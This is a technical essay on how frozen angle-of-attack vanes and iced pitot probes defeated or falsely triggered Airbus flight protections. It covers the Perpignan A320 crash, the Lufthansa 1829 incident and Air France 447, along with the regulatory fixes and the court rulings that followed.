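In Airbus's terms, alpha prot is the angle of attack at which the protection takes over, and alpha max is the maximum that full back-stick can command. With the stick released, the computers aim for alpha prot. The *Interim Report* (2015) on the Lufthansa flight by BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, explains that both limits fall as the Mach number rises. A constant reading can therefore be below alpha prot at one speed and above it at another.

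| | Perpignan | Lufthansa 1829 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen readings | 4.2° and 3.8° | 4.2° and 4.6° |
| Situation | 99 knots, flaps fully extended, 2,910 feet | Mach 0.675, flaps retracted, almost 31,000 feet |
| True angle of attack | About 20° | Between 3° and 4° |
| Alpha prot | Well above 4° | 4.2° |
| Result | Missed intervention | False intervention |

The true angles of attack are estimates, calculated as pitch minus climb angle. At Perpignan the nose was 18.6° up and the aircraft was sinking slightly, so the frozen vanes read about 16° too low. The Lufthansa aircraft had its nose 4.5° up and was climbing at roughly 1°, so its frozen vanes read about 1° too high.

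The third vane was correct on both flights, but it did not affect the protection. The A320 family's computers, like the A330's, use only the angles from air data units 1 and 2 unless they have rejected one of them.

### Water in the sensors at Perpignan

XL Airways Germany had leased the A320, registered D-AXLA, from Air New Zealand and was about to return it after maintenance and repainting at Perpignan. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage with water. The maintenance manual called for adhesive tape over the gaps around the angle-of-attack sensors, but the workers had probably not masked them properly, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report. Water got into the bodies of sensors 1 and 2 and stayed there. The sensor bodies sit inside the fuselage and, unlike the vanes outside, have no heaters.

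Seven people were on board: two pilots from XL Airways, a pilot and three engineers from Air New Zealand, and an official of New Zealand's aviation authority. The aircraft took off at 15:44 local time and reached 32,000 feet about 20 minutes later. Extracts from the BEA report in Albright (2016) show that between 16:04 and 16:06, the water froze on the sensors' internal bearings and both vanes stopped. Their readings were normal for cruise and close to each other, so the monitoring gave no warning.

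The aircraft compared two calculations of its weight, which could expose the fault. One computer used the lift equation to calculate weight from the angle of attack, and another subtracted the fuel burned from the takeoff weight. With the angle stuck and the flaps unchanged, the calculated lift coefficient is constant, so halving the airspeed cuts the first computer's result to a quarter. The discrepancy produced a CHECK GW message, for "gross weight", on a cockpit control unit. The crew did not notice it, and a pilot who did would still have had to work out that two frozen vanes had caused a weight message.

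### A test without a safe stopping point

The lease required a series of in-flight checks, which Air New Zealand had based on the manual Airbus test crews use when they hand new aircraft to customers. One check was to slow the aircraft until the low-speed protections activated. Airbus specified an altitude of about 14,000 feet for this check. Before slowing down, a test crew reviews the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight and decides how to end the check if the protection does not work.

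None of the three pilots had test-crew training. An air traffic controller had already refused their request to maneuver in ordinary traffic, so they were fitting the checks in where they could. During the approach to Perpignan, the captain suggested postponing the low-speed check until the next leg, to Frankfurt, or skipping it. Once below the clouds, at about 4,000 feet, he began it after all. He asked the Air New Zealand pilot for speeds. The pilot gave no numbers and told him to slow down until alpha floor, the automatic increase in thrust, activated, so the signal to end the test was the same activation they were testing for.

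At 16:44:30, the aircraft was level at 3,000 feet and 136 knots, with the landing gear down and the flaps fully extended. Over the next 28 seconds it slowed to 107 knots, the lowest speed that working protection should have allowed at its weight. The crew waited for the protection to act while the aircraft kept slowing, and the stall warning sounded after another seven seconds, at 99 knots.

The speed display was no help. It marks the speeds that correspond to alpha prot and alpha max, and the computers derive these from the measured angle. In steady flight at a given weight, the square of the speed times the lift coefficient is constant, so

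V_prot = V · √(C_L(α) / C_L(α_prot))

where V is the current speed. As the aircraft slows, the true α rises, which keeps V_prot in place on the scale while V approaches it. With α frozen and the flap setting and threshold unchanged, the square root is constant, so V_prot falls in proportion to V. If the root were 0.7, for example, the display would show a limit of 95 knots at 136 knots and 69 knots at 99 knots. The aircraft could never reach the marked limit, however slowly it flew. The BEA found exactly this proportional error in the displayed limits.

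A check before the test could have revealed the frozen vanes. According to a passage of the BEA report discussed on a pilots' forum (NigelOnDraft and vilas, 2015), crews following an Airbus test manual stabilize the speed, record all three angles of attack and compare them with the aircraft's attitude. At a low, steady speed, the difference between two vanes at 4° and a third at a much larger angle would have been easy to notice. But the BEA found no procedure for check flights in the documents available to airlines.

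### Two stalls in a minute

The false angle also left the aircraft badly trimmed. In normal law, the computers automatically trim the stabilizer nose-up as the aircraft slows. The protection stops further nose-up trim above alpha prot, but the measured angle never reached alpha prot. Between 16:44:30 and 16:45:05, the stabilizer moved from 4.4° to 11.2° nose-up, the limit of the electric trim, and it stayed there until the end of the flight.

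| Time | Speed | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:44:58 | 107 knots | 2,940 feet | Working protection would have stopped the deceleration |
| 16:45:05 | 99 knots | 2,910 feet | Stall warning; the captain applies full thrust within a second |
| 16:45:15 | 100 knots | 2,580 feet | 50° of bank to the right; normal law changes to direct law |
| 16:45:20 | 138 knots | About 2,300 feet | Wings nearly level, nose 7° up |
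| 16:45:44 | Below 40 knots | 3,788 feet | Nose 57° up |
| 16:46:01 | 183 knots | 1,620 feet | Nose 51° down |
| 16:46:07 | 263 knots | 340 feet | Recording ends |

The third vane triggered the first warning, because a single high reading is enough. The captain followed the approach-to-stall technique of the time, adding full thrust and moving the stick forward. The aircraft rolled left, then right, and the three airspeed measurements diverged in the uneven airflow. The flight control system treated the divergence as a failure of all three air data computers and changed to direct law, which has no automatic trim. The displays showed USE MAN PITCH TRIM, an instruction to use the trim wheel.

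The aircraft came out of the first stall. By 16:45:20 it had enough speed, and the captain briefly let the stick return to neutral. But the stabilizer was still set fully nose-up, and engines mounted below the wings push the nose up at full thrust. Together, these effects were now stronger than the elevators, so the nose rose to 57° even though the captain held the stick forward for much of the climb, and the aircraft stalled again. Turning the trim wheel or reducing thrust could have stopped the pitch-up, but none of the pilots touched the wheel, and the captain did not reduce thrust for more than a moment. The aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing everyone on board.

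In its statement of the cause, which the Aviation Safety Network reproduces, the BEA cites both the improvised demonstration and the frozen vanes that prevented the protection from acting. Neither would probably have led to an accident by itself. An airline crew on an ordinary flight would have had little reason to slow to 107 knots, and the ice could have melted without anyone learning that the protection had been missing. With working vanes, the protection would most likely have activated during the demonstration, although attempting it at such a low height would still have been reckless.

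Airline pilots had learned to respond to an approaching stall mainly by adding thrust, and here thrust helped cause the second stall. The BEA recommended better training in keeping control of pitch near a stall. It also asked EASA to study how to make crews notice a change of control law and understand its immediate consequences.

### A threshold that fell below the reading

Lufthansa 1829 left Bilbao for Munich in rain at 07:48 with 109 people on board. The aircraft had spent the night at the airport. Eight minutes after departure, at about 19,500 feet and an outside temperature of −35°C, the first angle-of-attack vane stopped moving. The second stopped within about a minute. According to Airbus' analysis for the BFU, the angle of attack used by the computers stayed at 4.5° for about an hour and a half.

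The false reading had no effect at first because it was below alpha prot. But an airliner's Mach number normally rises during a climb, and alpha prot fell as it rose. The captain noticed the alpha prot band on the speed display rising unusually fast. This happened because α was fixed while α_prot was falling, so the square root in the formula for V_prot grew toward 1 and the marked limit approached the aircraft's actual speed. To the pilots, this looked like a shrinking margin above the stall. The first officer reduced the climb from about 800 to 500 feet per minute to let the aircraft accelerate. That would have been sensible if the display had been right, but the higher Mach number lowered alpha prot further.

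The problem had not shown while the autopilot was engaged, because the protection then takes over only when the measured angle exceeds alpha prot by 1°. In manual flight, it takes over as soon as the measured angle exceeds alpha prot. At 08:03:52, with alpha prot at 4.2° and the measured angle at 4.5°, the first officer disconnected the autopilot and briefly pushed the stick forward. The protection activated immediately and lowered the nose further.

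With a working vane, the measured angle would have fallen as the nose went down, and the protection would have eased off. The frozen vanes broke this feedback. Their reading stayed at 4.5° while the aircraft gained speed in the descent. As the Mach number rose, the alpha prot threshold fell, so the reading was further above it the more the aircraft responded.

The first officer pulled the stick back, reaching three-quarters of its travel over 15 seconds. The nose still dropped from 4.5° up to 3.5° down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, he said the aircraft was barely responding, and the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The descent slowed, and by 08:05:20 the aircraft was flying level at 27,000 feet and Mach 0.79, with the stick held two-thirds of the way back.

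That stick position suggests how little control was left. The stick commands an angle between alpha prot and alpha max, and the nose stays level only if the commanded angle matches the frozen 4.5°. If the command increases evenly with stick travel, about a fifth of the travel would have been enough at Mach 0.675, where the limits were 4.2° and 5.8°. At Mach 0.79, it took two-thirds, so if the limits were still 1.6° apart, alpha max was only about 0.5° above the frozen reading. Had alpha max fallen below 4.5°, even full back-stick would have commanded too small an angle, and the nose would have kept dropping. This simple calculation ignores much of the real control law, but it leads to the worst case described in EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014), an emergency directive for the A330 and A340, which have the same systems. In that case, the pilots cannot stop the nose-down movement even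 with the stick fully back.

### Switching off the protection

The captain had to keep pulling back on the stick for almost an hour. When the protection activated, it stored the trim position and allowed no further nose-up trim, so he could not use trim to avoid pulling. The autopilot would not engage either. The crew compared pitch and engine power with the values in their handbook and confirmed that the airspeed was correct, but found no procedure that matched the problem. They reset two of the flight control computers, one after the other, but this changed nothing.

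At 08:04:54, about a minute after the upset began, the computers rejected unit 3 because the reading from the third vane, the only one still working, differed from the others by more than the permitted amount. The crew later found the fault message "PH6 AOA3", which wrongly identified that vane as faulty. Lufthansa's technicians suggested by text message that the crew look at the three angles and switch off unit 3 if necessary. The crew switched it off at 08:36, which had no effect because the computers were already ignoring it, and then switched it back on.

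The aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to the ground at 08:11. By 08:52, the technicians had worked out that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. They suggested switching off units 1 and 2, which would put the aircraft in alternate law. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough. The crew did this at 08:59. The stick could return to neutral, the automatic trim worked again and the autopilot engaged. The aircraft landed in Munich at 09:49, and nobody was hurt.

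Switching off unit 2 left the flight control computers with only unit 1, because they had already rejected unit 3. Unit 1's vane was still frozen, so the computers had no correct angle. Normal law needs more than one unit, so they changed to alternate law, which removed the angle-of-attack protection. The pilots regained control because the computers no longer acted on the false angle.

This was a real override, but the crew needed 55 minutes and help from the ground to find it. They had that time because the aircraft was high. The Perpignan crew began their test so low that a 4,000-foot descent would have ended in the sea.

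### EASA's emergency procedure

EASA already knew about this kind of failure. In 2012, all the vanes on an A330 stuck during a climb, and the protection activated as the Mach number rose, according to *US FAA and EASA issue Emergency Airworthiness Directive on Airbus A320 family* (2012). The sensors on that aircraft had conical mounting plates. EASA (2012) gave A320 crews an emergency procedure that included switching off two air data units. A directive that took effect in February 2013 gave airlines five months to replace the conical plates with flat ones. Earlier in 2014, EASA (2014) had warned again that two or three vanes stuck at the same angle could trigger the protection. Yet the Lufthansa crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook, and the BFU does not mention the 2012 procedure.

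After the Lufthansa incident, Airbus sent airlines a new procedure on December 8, 2014. EASA made it mandatory the next day, and airlines had to add it to the flight manual and inform their crews before the next flight. The American version, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015), gives three signs that call for it:

- The nose keeps going down, back-stick cannot stop it, and the speed is above the lowest the crew can normally select.
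- In steady, wings-level flight, the red alpha max strip on the speed display completely covers the alpha prot strip.
- During a maneuver with the autopilot on and the speed brakes retracted, the alpha prot strip moves rapidly by more than 30 knots.

In each case, the pilots keep one air data unit on and switch off the other two. They do not have to know which vanes have frozen, because normal law cannot run on a single unit, whichever one it is. They therefore avoid the diagnosis that took Lufthansa's technicians most of an hour. The second and third signs may also let them act before the nose drops.

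A crew that chooses which unit to keep without diagnosing the fault may keep one with a frozen vane. With the protection gone, they depend on the stall warning, which a vane stuck at a cruise angle is unlikely to trigger. The FAA cautions that the display may also show a false stall-warning speed and suggests that crews consider using the flight path vector, a symbol showing the aircraft's actual direction of travel. In cruise, with the airspeed readings intact, weaker stall protection is better than an uncontrollable descent.

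The procedure is of little help in a failure like the one at Perpignan. When the protection fails to intervene, it causes no unwanted movement, and the three signs apply to a limit that is too high or moves abruptly, whereas the limit displayed to the Perpignan crew was too low.

### New vanes and better monitoring

Regulators then tried to make freezing less likely. The FAA attributed the Lufthansa blockage to water that froze under part of the vane assembly. An examination at the manufacturer had found no contamination, damage or defect to explain it, but any ice would have melted long before then. EASA's *Navigation* (2015) concluded that certain older sensors from two manufacturers appeared more susceptible to harsh conditions than a newer Thales model designed for heavy rain. EASA ordered airlines to replace the affected captain's and first officer's sensors within 7 months on the A318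 and A321 and 22 months on the A319 and A320. It later shortened the deadline for one sensor model.

One of the older models could stay in the third, standby position. If that vane freezes alone, the other two can outvote it. Mixing manufacturers may also make it less likely that all three vanes freeze together, although EASA does not give this as a reason.

Even with better sensors, the computers could not recognize a frozen pair, so Airbus also changed the software. The new version, L97+, improved the detection of stuck vanes, "including multiple AOA blockages" (FAA, 2016). The FAA required it on all American A320-family aircraft within 5 to 25 months, depending on the aircraft and its sensors.

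The directive does not describe the detection method. One possible method is to look for a reading that stays constant when it should change. A vane in moving air is seldom still, and a turn, a change of speed or a change of flap setting should alter its angle. The BFU received analyses of airline flight data that searched for such constant readings. At Perpignan, the aircraft turned, descended and slowed from about 300 knots in the 40 minutes after the vanes froze, so a monitor would have had plenty of expected changes to check for. In a long, smooth cruise, a healthy vane also moves very little, so a monitor of this kind may not be able to distinguish it from a frozen one until the aircraft maneuvers.

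A synthetic angle of attack would have worked well at Perpignan, where the error grew to about 16°. On the Lufthansa flight, the error was only about a degree when the protection activated, and rising or sinking air could shift the estimate by that much. A check for constant readings doesn't depend on the size of the error, and it would have had several minutes of frozen data by then.

| Measure | What it can detect or prevent | Main gap |
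|---|---|---|
| Comparing the three vanes | One vane that differs from the other two | Two vanes stuck at similar angles |
| Comparing the two calculated weights | A false angle that persists as speed changes | The crew has to notice and interpret the message |
| Emergency procedure | A false intervention, or warning signs on the speed display | A protection that silently fails to act |
| Replacing the vanes | Makes freezing less likely | Detects nothing |
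| Monitoring for stuck vanes | One or several stuck vanes | Steady flight may hide the fault |

L97+ was followed by an FAA rule, published by the U.S. Department of Transportation, that required another software update after reports of multiple blocked vanes. EASA's *Navigation* (2018) allowed airlines to remove the emergency procedure from the flight manual if an aircraft had approved sensors and recent enough software. L97+ was enough for the A320, but the A318, A319 and A321 needed a later version, L99. Removing the procedure spares crews a drastic response to ambiguous signs on a display, but if the new monitoring misses two frozen vanes, they may have to work out for themselves that switching off air data units will restore their control.

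## Air France 447: protection withdrawn when all airspeeds became unreliable

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes of an Air France A330 flying at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Unlike the computers on the Airbus flights described so far, which went on using false data, this aircraft's computers detected within two seconds that the airspeed readings were wrong. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, which has no angle-of-attack protection. The aircraft was still flying normally, and its three angle-of-attack vanes still worked. But the pilot at the controls raised the nose, the wing stalled, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

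Searchers took almost two years to find the wreck, 3,900 meters down. The technical details below come from the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), which is based on the recorders they brought up.

### Ice inside the probes

Ice crystals at high altitude bounce off the outside of an aircraft without leaving visible ice. Some enter the pitot probes, where a heater melts them and the water runs out through drain holes. If crystals enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them, they build up inside the tube and block the oncoming air. The measured pressure then falls toward that of still air, and the airspeed reading drops sharply. Once the crystals thin out, the heater clears the tube and the reading recovers, usually within a minute or two. The investigation found no malfunction in the computers that controlled the heaters on flight 447.

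The BEA illustrates how the error spreads to other values with an A330-200 that has a 30-knot headwind and whose measured Mach number drops from 0.8 to 0.3:

| Quantity | True value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed on the display | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | About 34,700 feet |
| Outside temperature | −54°C | −31°C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

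The altitude changes because the air data unit corrects its static pressure for the Mach number. The computed wind is the difference between the ground speed from the inertial unit and the true airspeed. No real wind shifts by 279 knots in a few seconds, so the inertial ground speed provided evidence, independent of the probes, that the airspeed was false.

### How the computers detected the fault

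The A330's flight control computers use the usual median vote for airspeed. If they have already rejected one unit and the readings from the other two then differ, they reject those too and switch to alternate law.

That handles a single blocked probe. But two probes that ice up together can pull the median down, as two frozen vanes overrode the third near Perpignan. The computers therefore also monitor the voted airspeed and change to alternate law if it falls by more than 30 knots in one second. Slowing that fast would take a deceleration of more than 1.5 g, which an airliner can't physically achieve, so the check works even when the probes agree.

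On flight 447, the airspeed readings from units 1 and 2 fell within about a second and a half of each other, and by 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot was off and the aircraft was in alternate law. Unit 3's reading fell two seconds later. The crew lost automatic thrust control as a result, and the flight director, which displays steering commands, went blank.

The angle-of-attack protection could not stay active even though the vanes worked, because its limit depended on Mach number. The blocked probes gave a falsely low Mach number, which would have set that limit too high for cruise.

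The particular variant, alternate 2B, is the one the computers use when they have rejected all three air data units. It left the crew with the following:

| Function | In alternate 2B |
|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack protection | Lost |
| Low-speed and high-speed protection | Lost |
| Bank limit | Lost |
| Limit speeds marked on the speed display | Lost |
| Load-factor limit | Kept |
| Pitch control | Kept: the stick still commands load factor |
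| Automatic pitch trim | Kept |
| Roll control | Changed: the stick moves the ailerons and spoilers directly |
| Stall warning | Available, with a threshold that depends on Mach number |

So the stick worked as usual for pitch but not for roll. The pilot had to correct every disturbance in bank himself, but the computers would have held the flight path nearly level without any pitch input from him.

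On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who lets the speed decay has to pull harder and harder to stay level, and the increasing force serves as a warning. The A330 trims itself and holds its path, so it can slow to a stall with the stick centered. Regulators had accepted this departure from the usual rules because the envelope protections made it safe. In alternate 2B the protections were gone, but the pilot still didn't have to pull harder as the aircraft slowed. The BEA thinks this may have helped keep the pilot from noticing the approaching stall.

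### From level cruise to a stall

The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right seat, who was flying, had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one in the left seat had 6,547. They were flying at night in light turbulence, at the edge of a cloud layer.

When the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying responded with large roll inputs and also pulled the stick back. In a simulation without his inputs, the aircraft slowly banked, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

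| Time (UTC) | Altitude | Pitch | Angle of attack | Sidestick | Airspeed and stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 35,000 feet | Near level | | Nose-up and left | Airspeeds fall |
| 02:10:16 | Climbing | Rising to 11° | | Nose-up, large roll inputs | Two brief warnings have sounded |
| 02:10:36 | Above 37,000 feet | Falling | | Some nose-down inputs | Left display valid again, 223 knots |
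| 02:10:51 | 37,500 feet | 7° and rising | About 6° | Nose-up | Continuous warning begins |
| About 02:11:06 | Near its peak of 38,000 feet | Rising to 16° | Rising to 16° | Nose-up | All three displays valid, 185 knots |
| 02:11:45 | About 35,000 feet | Up to 15° | Over 40° | Nose-up and full left | Airspeeds invalid, warning stops |
| About 02:12:17 | Below 31,500 feet | Falling | Falling, but at least 35° | Nose-down | Airspeeds valid, warning returns |
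| 02:14:28 | Sea level | 16° | | | Impact, descending at 10,900 feet per minute |

The climb used up the aircraft's speed. Ignoring thrust and drag, an aircraft that climbs a height h slows from v₁ to

v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gh)

Trading speed for a 2,000-foot climb would slow the aircraft from a true airspeed of 460 knots to about 410. In the thinner air, the displayed speed would fall from 275 knots to roughly 235. The climb therefore accounts for some 40 of the 50 knots that the aircraft lost in the first half minute. Low thrust probably caused most of the rest. The engines were at 84% of their maximum fan speed when level flight needed 95%, because the automatic thrust system had been slowing the aircraft for turbulence and then locked at its last setting.

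At Mach 0.8, an A330 cruises about 1.5° below the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning, so the pilot had little room to pull up before the warning sounded. The automatic trim then followed his inputs and moved the stabilizer from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute. It stayed there until the end of the flight.

The left display showed false airspeeds for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 seconds and the right display for at most 61 seconds. The right display probably took longer to recover because the copilot in the left seat switched it to unit 3 just as unit 2 was about to recover. All three displays were correct for more than half a minute while the stall warning sounded.

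Stall protection did not return when the airspeed readings recovered, because the computers stayed in alternate 2B law for the rest of the flight. One argument for such a latch is that unit 1's airspeed fell, recovered and fell again within four seconds, and a control law that followed it would have changed the feel of the stick each time. But the latch also means that a fault lasting a minute removes the protection until landing. In this case, restoring normal law might not have helped, because by the time all three displays agreed, the angle of attack was already well past the warning threshold, and the protection is designed to prevent a stall, not to recover from one.

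### A warning that stopped during the stall

With the protection gone, the stall warning was the last automatic defense. It sounds when

max {αᵢ : vᵢ ≥ 60 knots} > α_w(M)

where αᵢ and vᵢ are the angle of attack and airspeed from unit i, and α_w is a threshold that falls as the Mach number M rises. If several Mach numbers are valid, the computer takes the highest. The vanes supply only αᵢ. Both v and M come from the pitot probes, so blocked probes can silence the warning in two ways.

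One way faulty airspeeds can silence the stall warning is by raising its threshold, the angle of attack at which it sounds. In the opening seconds of the emergency, the pilot flying pulled back on the sidestick and set off the warning twice, for 0.9 and 0.4 seconds. The BEA calculated that the second warning should have lasted about two seconds longer and that another should have followed. But all three Mach numbers had probably become so low that the threshold jumped to about 10°, far above the actual angle. The copilot in the left seat heard only fragments of the warning and asked, "What is that?"

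The second is through the 60-knot rule. A vane needs enough airflow to line up with it, so at very low speed its reading could set off false warnings. A unit that measures less than 60 knots therefore marks its angle of attack invalid, and if all three units do this, the stall warning stops. The designers had presumably not considered that all three measurements could be that low in flight.

Flight 447 was moving much faster than 60 knots. Its last recorded ground speed was 107 knots and it was falling at about 108 knots, for a combined speed of roughly 150 knots. But the air was coming steeply from below, and forward-facing probes measure such a flow badly. These two speeds put the flight path 45° below the horizon. With the nose 16° up, the angle of attack was about 61°, ignoring wind, and this estimate doesn't depend on pitot data.

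The stall warning stopped at 02:11:45, just after the captain returned to the cockpit, and then restarted ten times. When the pilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack fell, the measured airspeed rose past 60 knots and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, which made the warning stop again. To a crew that did not know the warning was disabled below 60 knots, lowering the nose seemed to cause the stall warning, even though it was the correct input.

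The 60-knot rule does not explain why the aircraft stalled. Before the stall warning became intermittent, it had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot had mentioned it. The BEA judged that the aircraft was probably beyond recovery by then.

The logic was flawed because the stall warning was silent both when the angle of attack was safe and when no unit had a valid reading. A warning that continued until a valid reading showed a safe angle would have distinguished the two cases, although it could also have kept a false warning sounding.

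### Steering commands that came back

The flight director had a similar but opposite fault. It shows two crossed bars on each pilot's main display, and a pilot who keeps them centered flies the path that the autopilot would fly. To calculate the bars, the guidance computers need at least two air data units and two inertial units that pass their validity checks. Without these, the bars disappear, but the flight director stays switched on. The bars return automatically when two units have agreed again for about a second, whereas the autopilot and automatic thrust stay off until a pilot presses a button.

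The bars can return in a different mode from the one in which they vanished. Before the failure, they had been guiding the pilots to hold 35,000 feet. Investigators reconstructed what they showed afterwards:

| Period | Vertical command |
|---|---|
| 02:10:17 to 02:10:21 | Capture the cruise altitude |
| 02:10:26 to 02:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 02:10:42 to 02:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
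| 02:10:47 to 02:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 02:12:52 to 02:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

The 6,000-foot command matched the rate of climb the pilot had just produced by pulling up. The longest period began four seconds before the continuous stall warning and lasted for nearly all of it. An aircraft that is losing speed must keep raising its nose to hold a rate of climb, so the bars indicated more pitch while the stall warning required less. The mode was shown in small letters at the top of the display, and neither pilot read them out.

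Agreement between two airspeeds is also weak evidence that they are right. In two earlier incidents, crews re-engaged an autopilot while two airspeeds agreed but were both wrong.

It is uncertain how much the flight director bars influenced the pilot on flight 447. The BEA considers some influence likely, and the aircraft's pitch stayed close to the commanded value, on average slightly above it. But no recording shows where he was looking, and he had begun to pull up before any of these commands appeared. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but the crew never started the procedure.

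### What turned a minute of bad airspeed into a crash

Investigators, courts and companies all accept that ice started the sequence. They differ over why the aircraft did not simply fly on.

The pilots' inputs were the most direct cause. In the simulation without them, the aircraft stayed near its altitude. The BEA also studied 13 earlier cases of the same failure, unreliable airspeed in cruise, on A330s and A340s. All 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelope and, apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

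The same cases show that the Flight 447 crew was less unusual than the outcome suggests. None of the 13 crews appears to have carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The stall warning sounded in nine of the cases, and many crews who heard it in such incidents thought it didn't fit the situation. On another A330, flown by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed forward and kept control.

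In training, the Air France copilots had practiced stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. They had never practiced manual flying or the loss of airspeed readings at high altitude. The stall procedure was still the one the Perpignan captain had followed, which relied partly on full thrust. Full thrust helps a lot at low altitude, but at 37,500 feet the engines have little extra thrust available, and only a descent could have restored the speed. The pilot flying applied full thrust four seconds after reducing it, and soon asked his colleague to confirm it.

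The cockpit displays made the problem harder to diagnose. A monitor in the flight control computers detected the blocked probes, but the crew received no message that the airspeeds disagreed. Instead, the central display listed the consequences one after another, such as the autopilot disconnecting and the loss of protections. It gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have encouraged the pilot's fear of flying too fast. About a minute into the stall, he reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. No instrument showed the angle of attack.

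An earlier change of probes might have prevented the failure. The aircraft had Thales AA probes. In September 2007, Airbus recommended replacing these with the newer BA model, which it said performed better in heavy rain and severe icing. Airbus dropped the claim about icing in a November 2008 revision. Between February 2005 and March 2009, it learned of 16 incidents on A330s and A340s in which at least two probes had probably been blocked, nine of them in 2008. The airline Air Caraïbes replaced all its A330 probes and asked the French authorities what they thought of such incidents. On March 30, 2009, EASA concluded that a mandatory change was not justified. Air France began modifying its aircraft on May 30, two days before the accident.

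No one knows whether the BA probes would have saved flight 447. Thales found in tests in February 2009 that they performed better in ice than the AA, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft meets at altitude. The AA exceeded the certification standard, but that standard covered supercooled water up to 30,000 feet and down to −40°C, and most of the incidents had happened in colder air above 34,000 feet.

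The decision not to require new probes rested on a severity rating, as Boeing's treatment of MCAS had. Airbus rated a sudden loss of several airspeed readings as "major" because it assumed trained crews would recognize it and apply the procedure. It kept the rating after finding that the systems had worked as designed in all 16 incidents. The aircraft had come through safely, which hid the fact that in many such incidents the crew had not used the procedure, a defense on which the rating depended.

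The BEA's account of the accident starts with the blocked probes, continues with the pilots' inputs and their failure to link the lost airspeeds to a procedure, and ends with their failure to recognize the stall. It attributes these events to training, the surprise of the failure, the cockpit displays and warnings, and a reporting system that had not revealed how seldom crews used the procedure. The BEA concluded that the assumptions behind the "major" rating had not held on this flight. This combination of causes is a more convincing explanation than blaming the pilots or the automation alone. Withdrawing the protection left an aircraft that was easy to keep level, but it relied on two surprised pilots to work out that the airspeeds were unreliable, which the computers had already detected.

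### The criminal case

French investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus in 2019, but it later went to trial. In April 2023, a Paris court cleared both companies of involuntary manslaughter. The court found that they had made some errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

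On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that judgment and convicted both companies. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum €225,000, Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reported. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by addressing known risks sooner, including pitot icing and inadequate training.

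Both companies had denied the charges throughout. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), a statement issued the same day, Airbus pointed out that the verdict also contradicted the public prosecutors. It said it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Air France said it would appeal too, according to Statement's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026).

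The two judgments differ most over causation. Both courts found fault with the companies, but the first was not certain that better conduct would have saved the flight. The technical evidence is consistent with that doubt, since crews with similar training had survived the same failure and the newer probes might also have iced up. The appeal verdict leaves out the pilots, but that omission alone does not contradict the accident report, because the court was deciding criminal responsibility and French accident investigations do not assign blame or liability.

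### Probes, training and warnings after the accident

The first change came at the end of August 2009, when EASA ordered airlines to remove AA-model probes from A330s and A340s and to fit Goodrich probes in at least two of the three positions. The FAA in 2014 and EASA in 2015 added ice crystals to the icing conditions that new designs must withstand.

Stall training changed more fundamentally. In 2010, Airbus and other manufacturers adopted a procedure in which pilots first lower the nose, even if the aircraft loses height, and treat thrust as secondary. Since 2019, the FAA has required airline pilots to practice recovering from full stalls in a simulator, a rule that also followed other stall accidents. The BEA had asked for regular practice at high altitude and for exercises that include surprise, because pilots who know what a session will contain do not learn how it feels to be surprised.

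For the cockpit, its recommendations to EASA went through the weaknesses one by one:

- a review of how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low
- a visual stall warning in addition to the sound
- a specific message when a monitor detects a problem such as blocked probes
- a flight director that disappears, or gives suitable commands, when the stall warning sounds
- a review of whether a pilot should have to switch the flight director back on after it disappears

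It also asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display. These recommendations are meant to give the crew what they need to fly without the protection. None of them would have restored it after the probes cleared.

### Backup speed

A crew that has lost all three airspeeds can fly by pitch and thrust, using a table of settings that keep the aircraft level. Airbus also offers a more direct aid, the Back-Up Speed Scale, which appears when the pilots switch off all three air data units. It replaces the ordinary speed display with colored bands, based on the angle of attack, that show whether the aircraft is too slow, too fast or in a safe range.

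The principle is the lift equation, solved for speed instead of lift:

V = √(2nW / (ρ · S · C_L(α)))

where n is the load factor, W the weight, ρ the air density and S the wing area. If the computer knows the weight and the vanes give α, it can infer the speed without any pitot probe.

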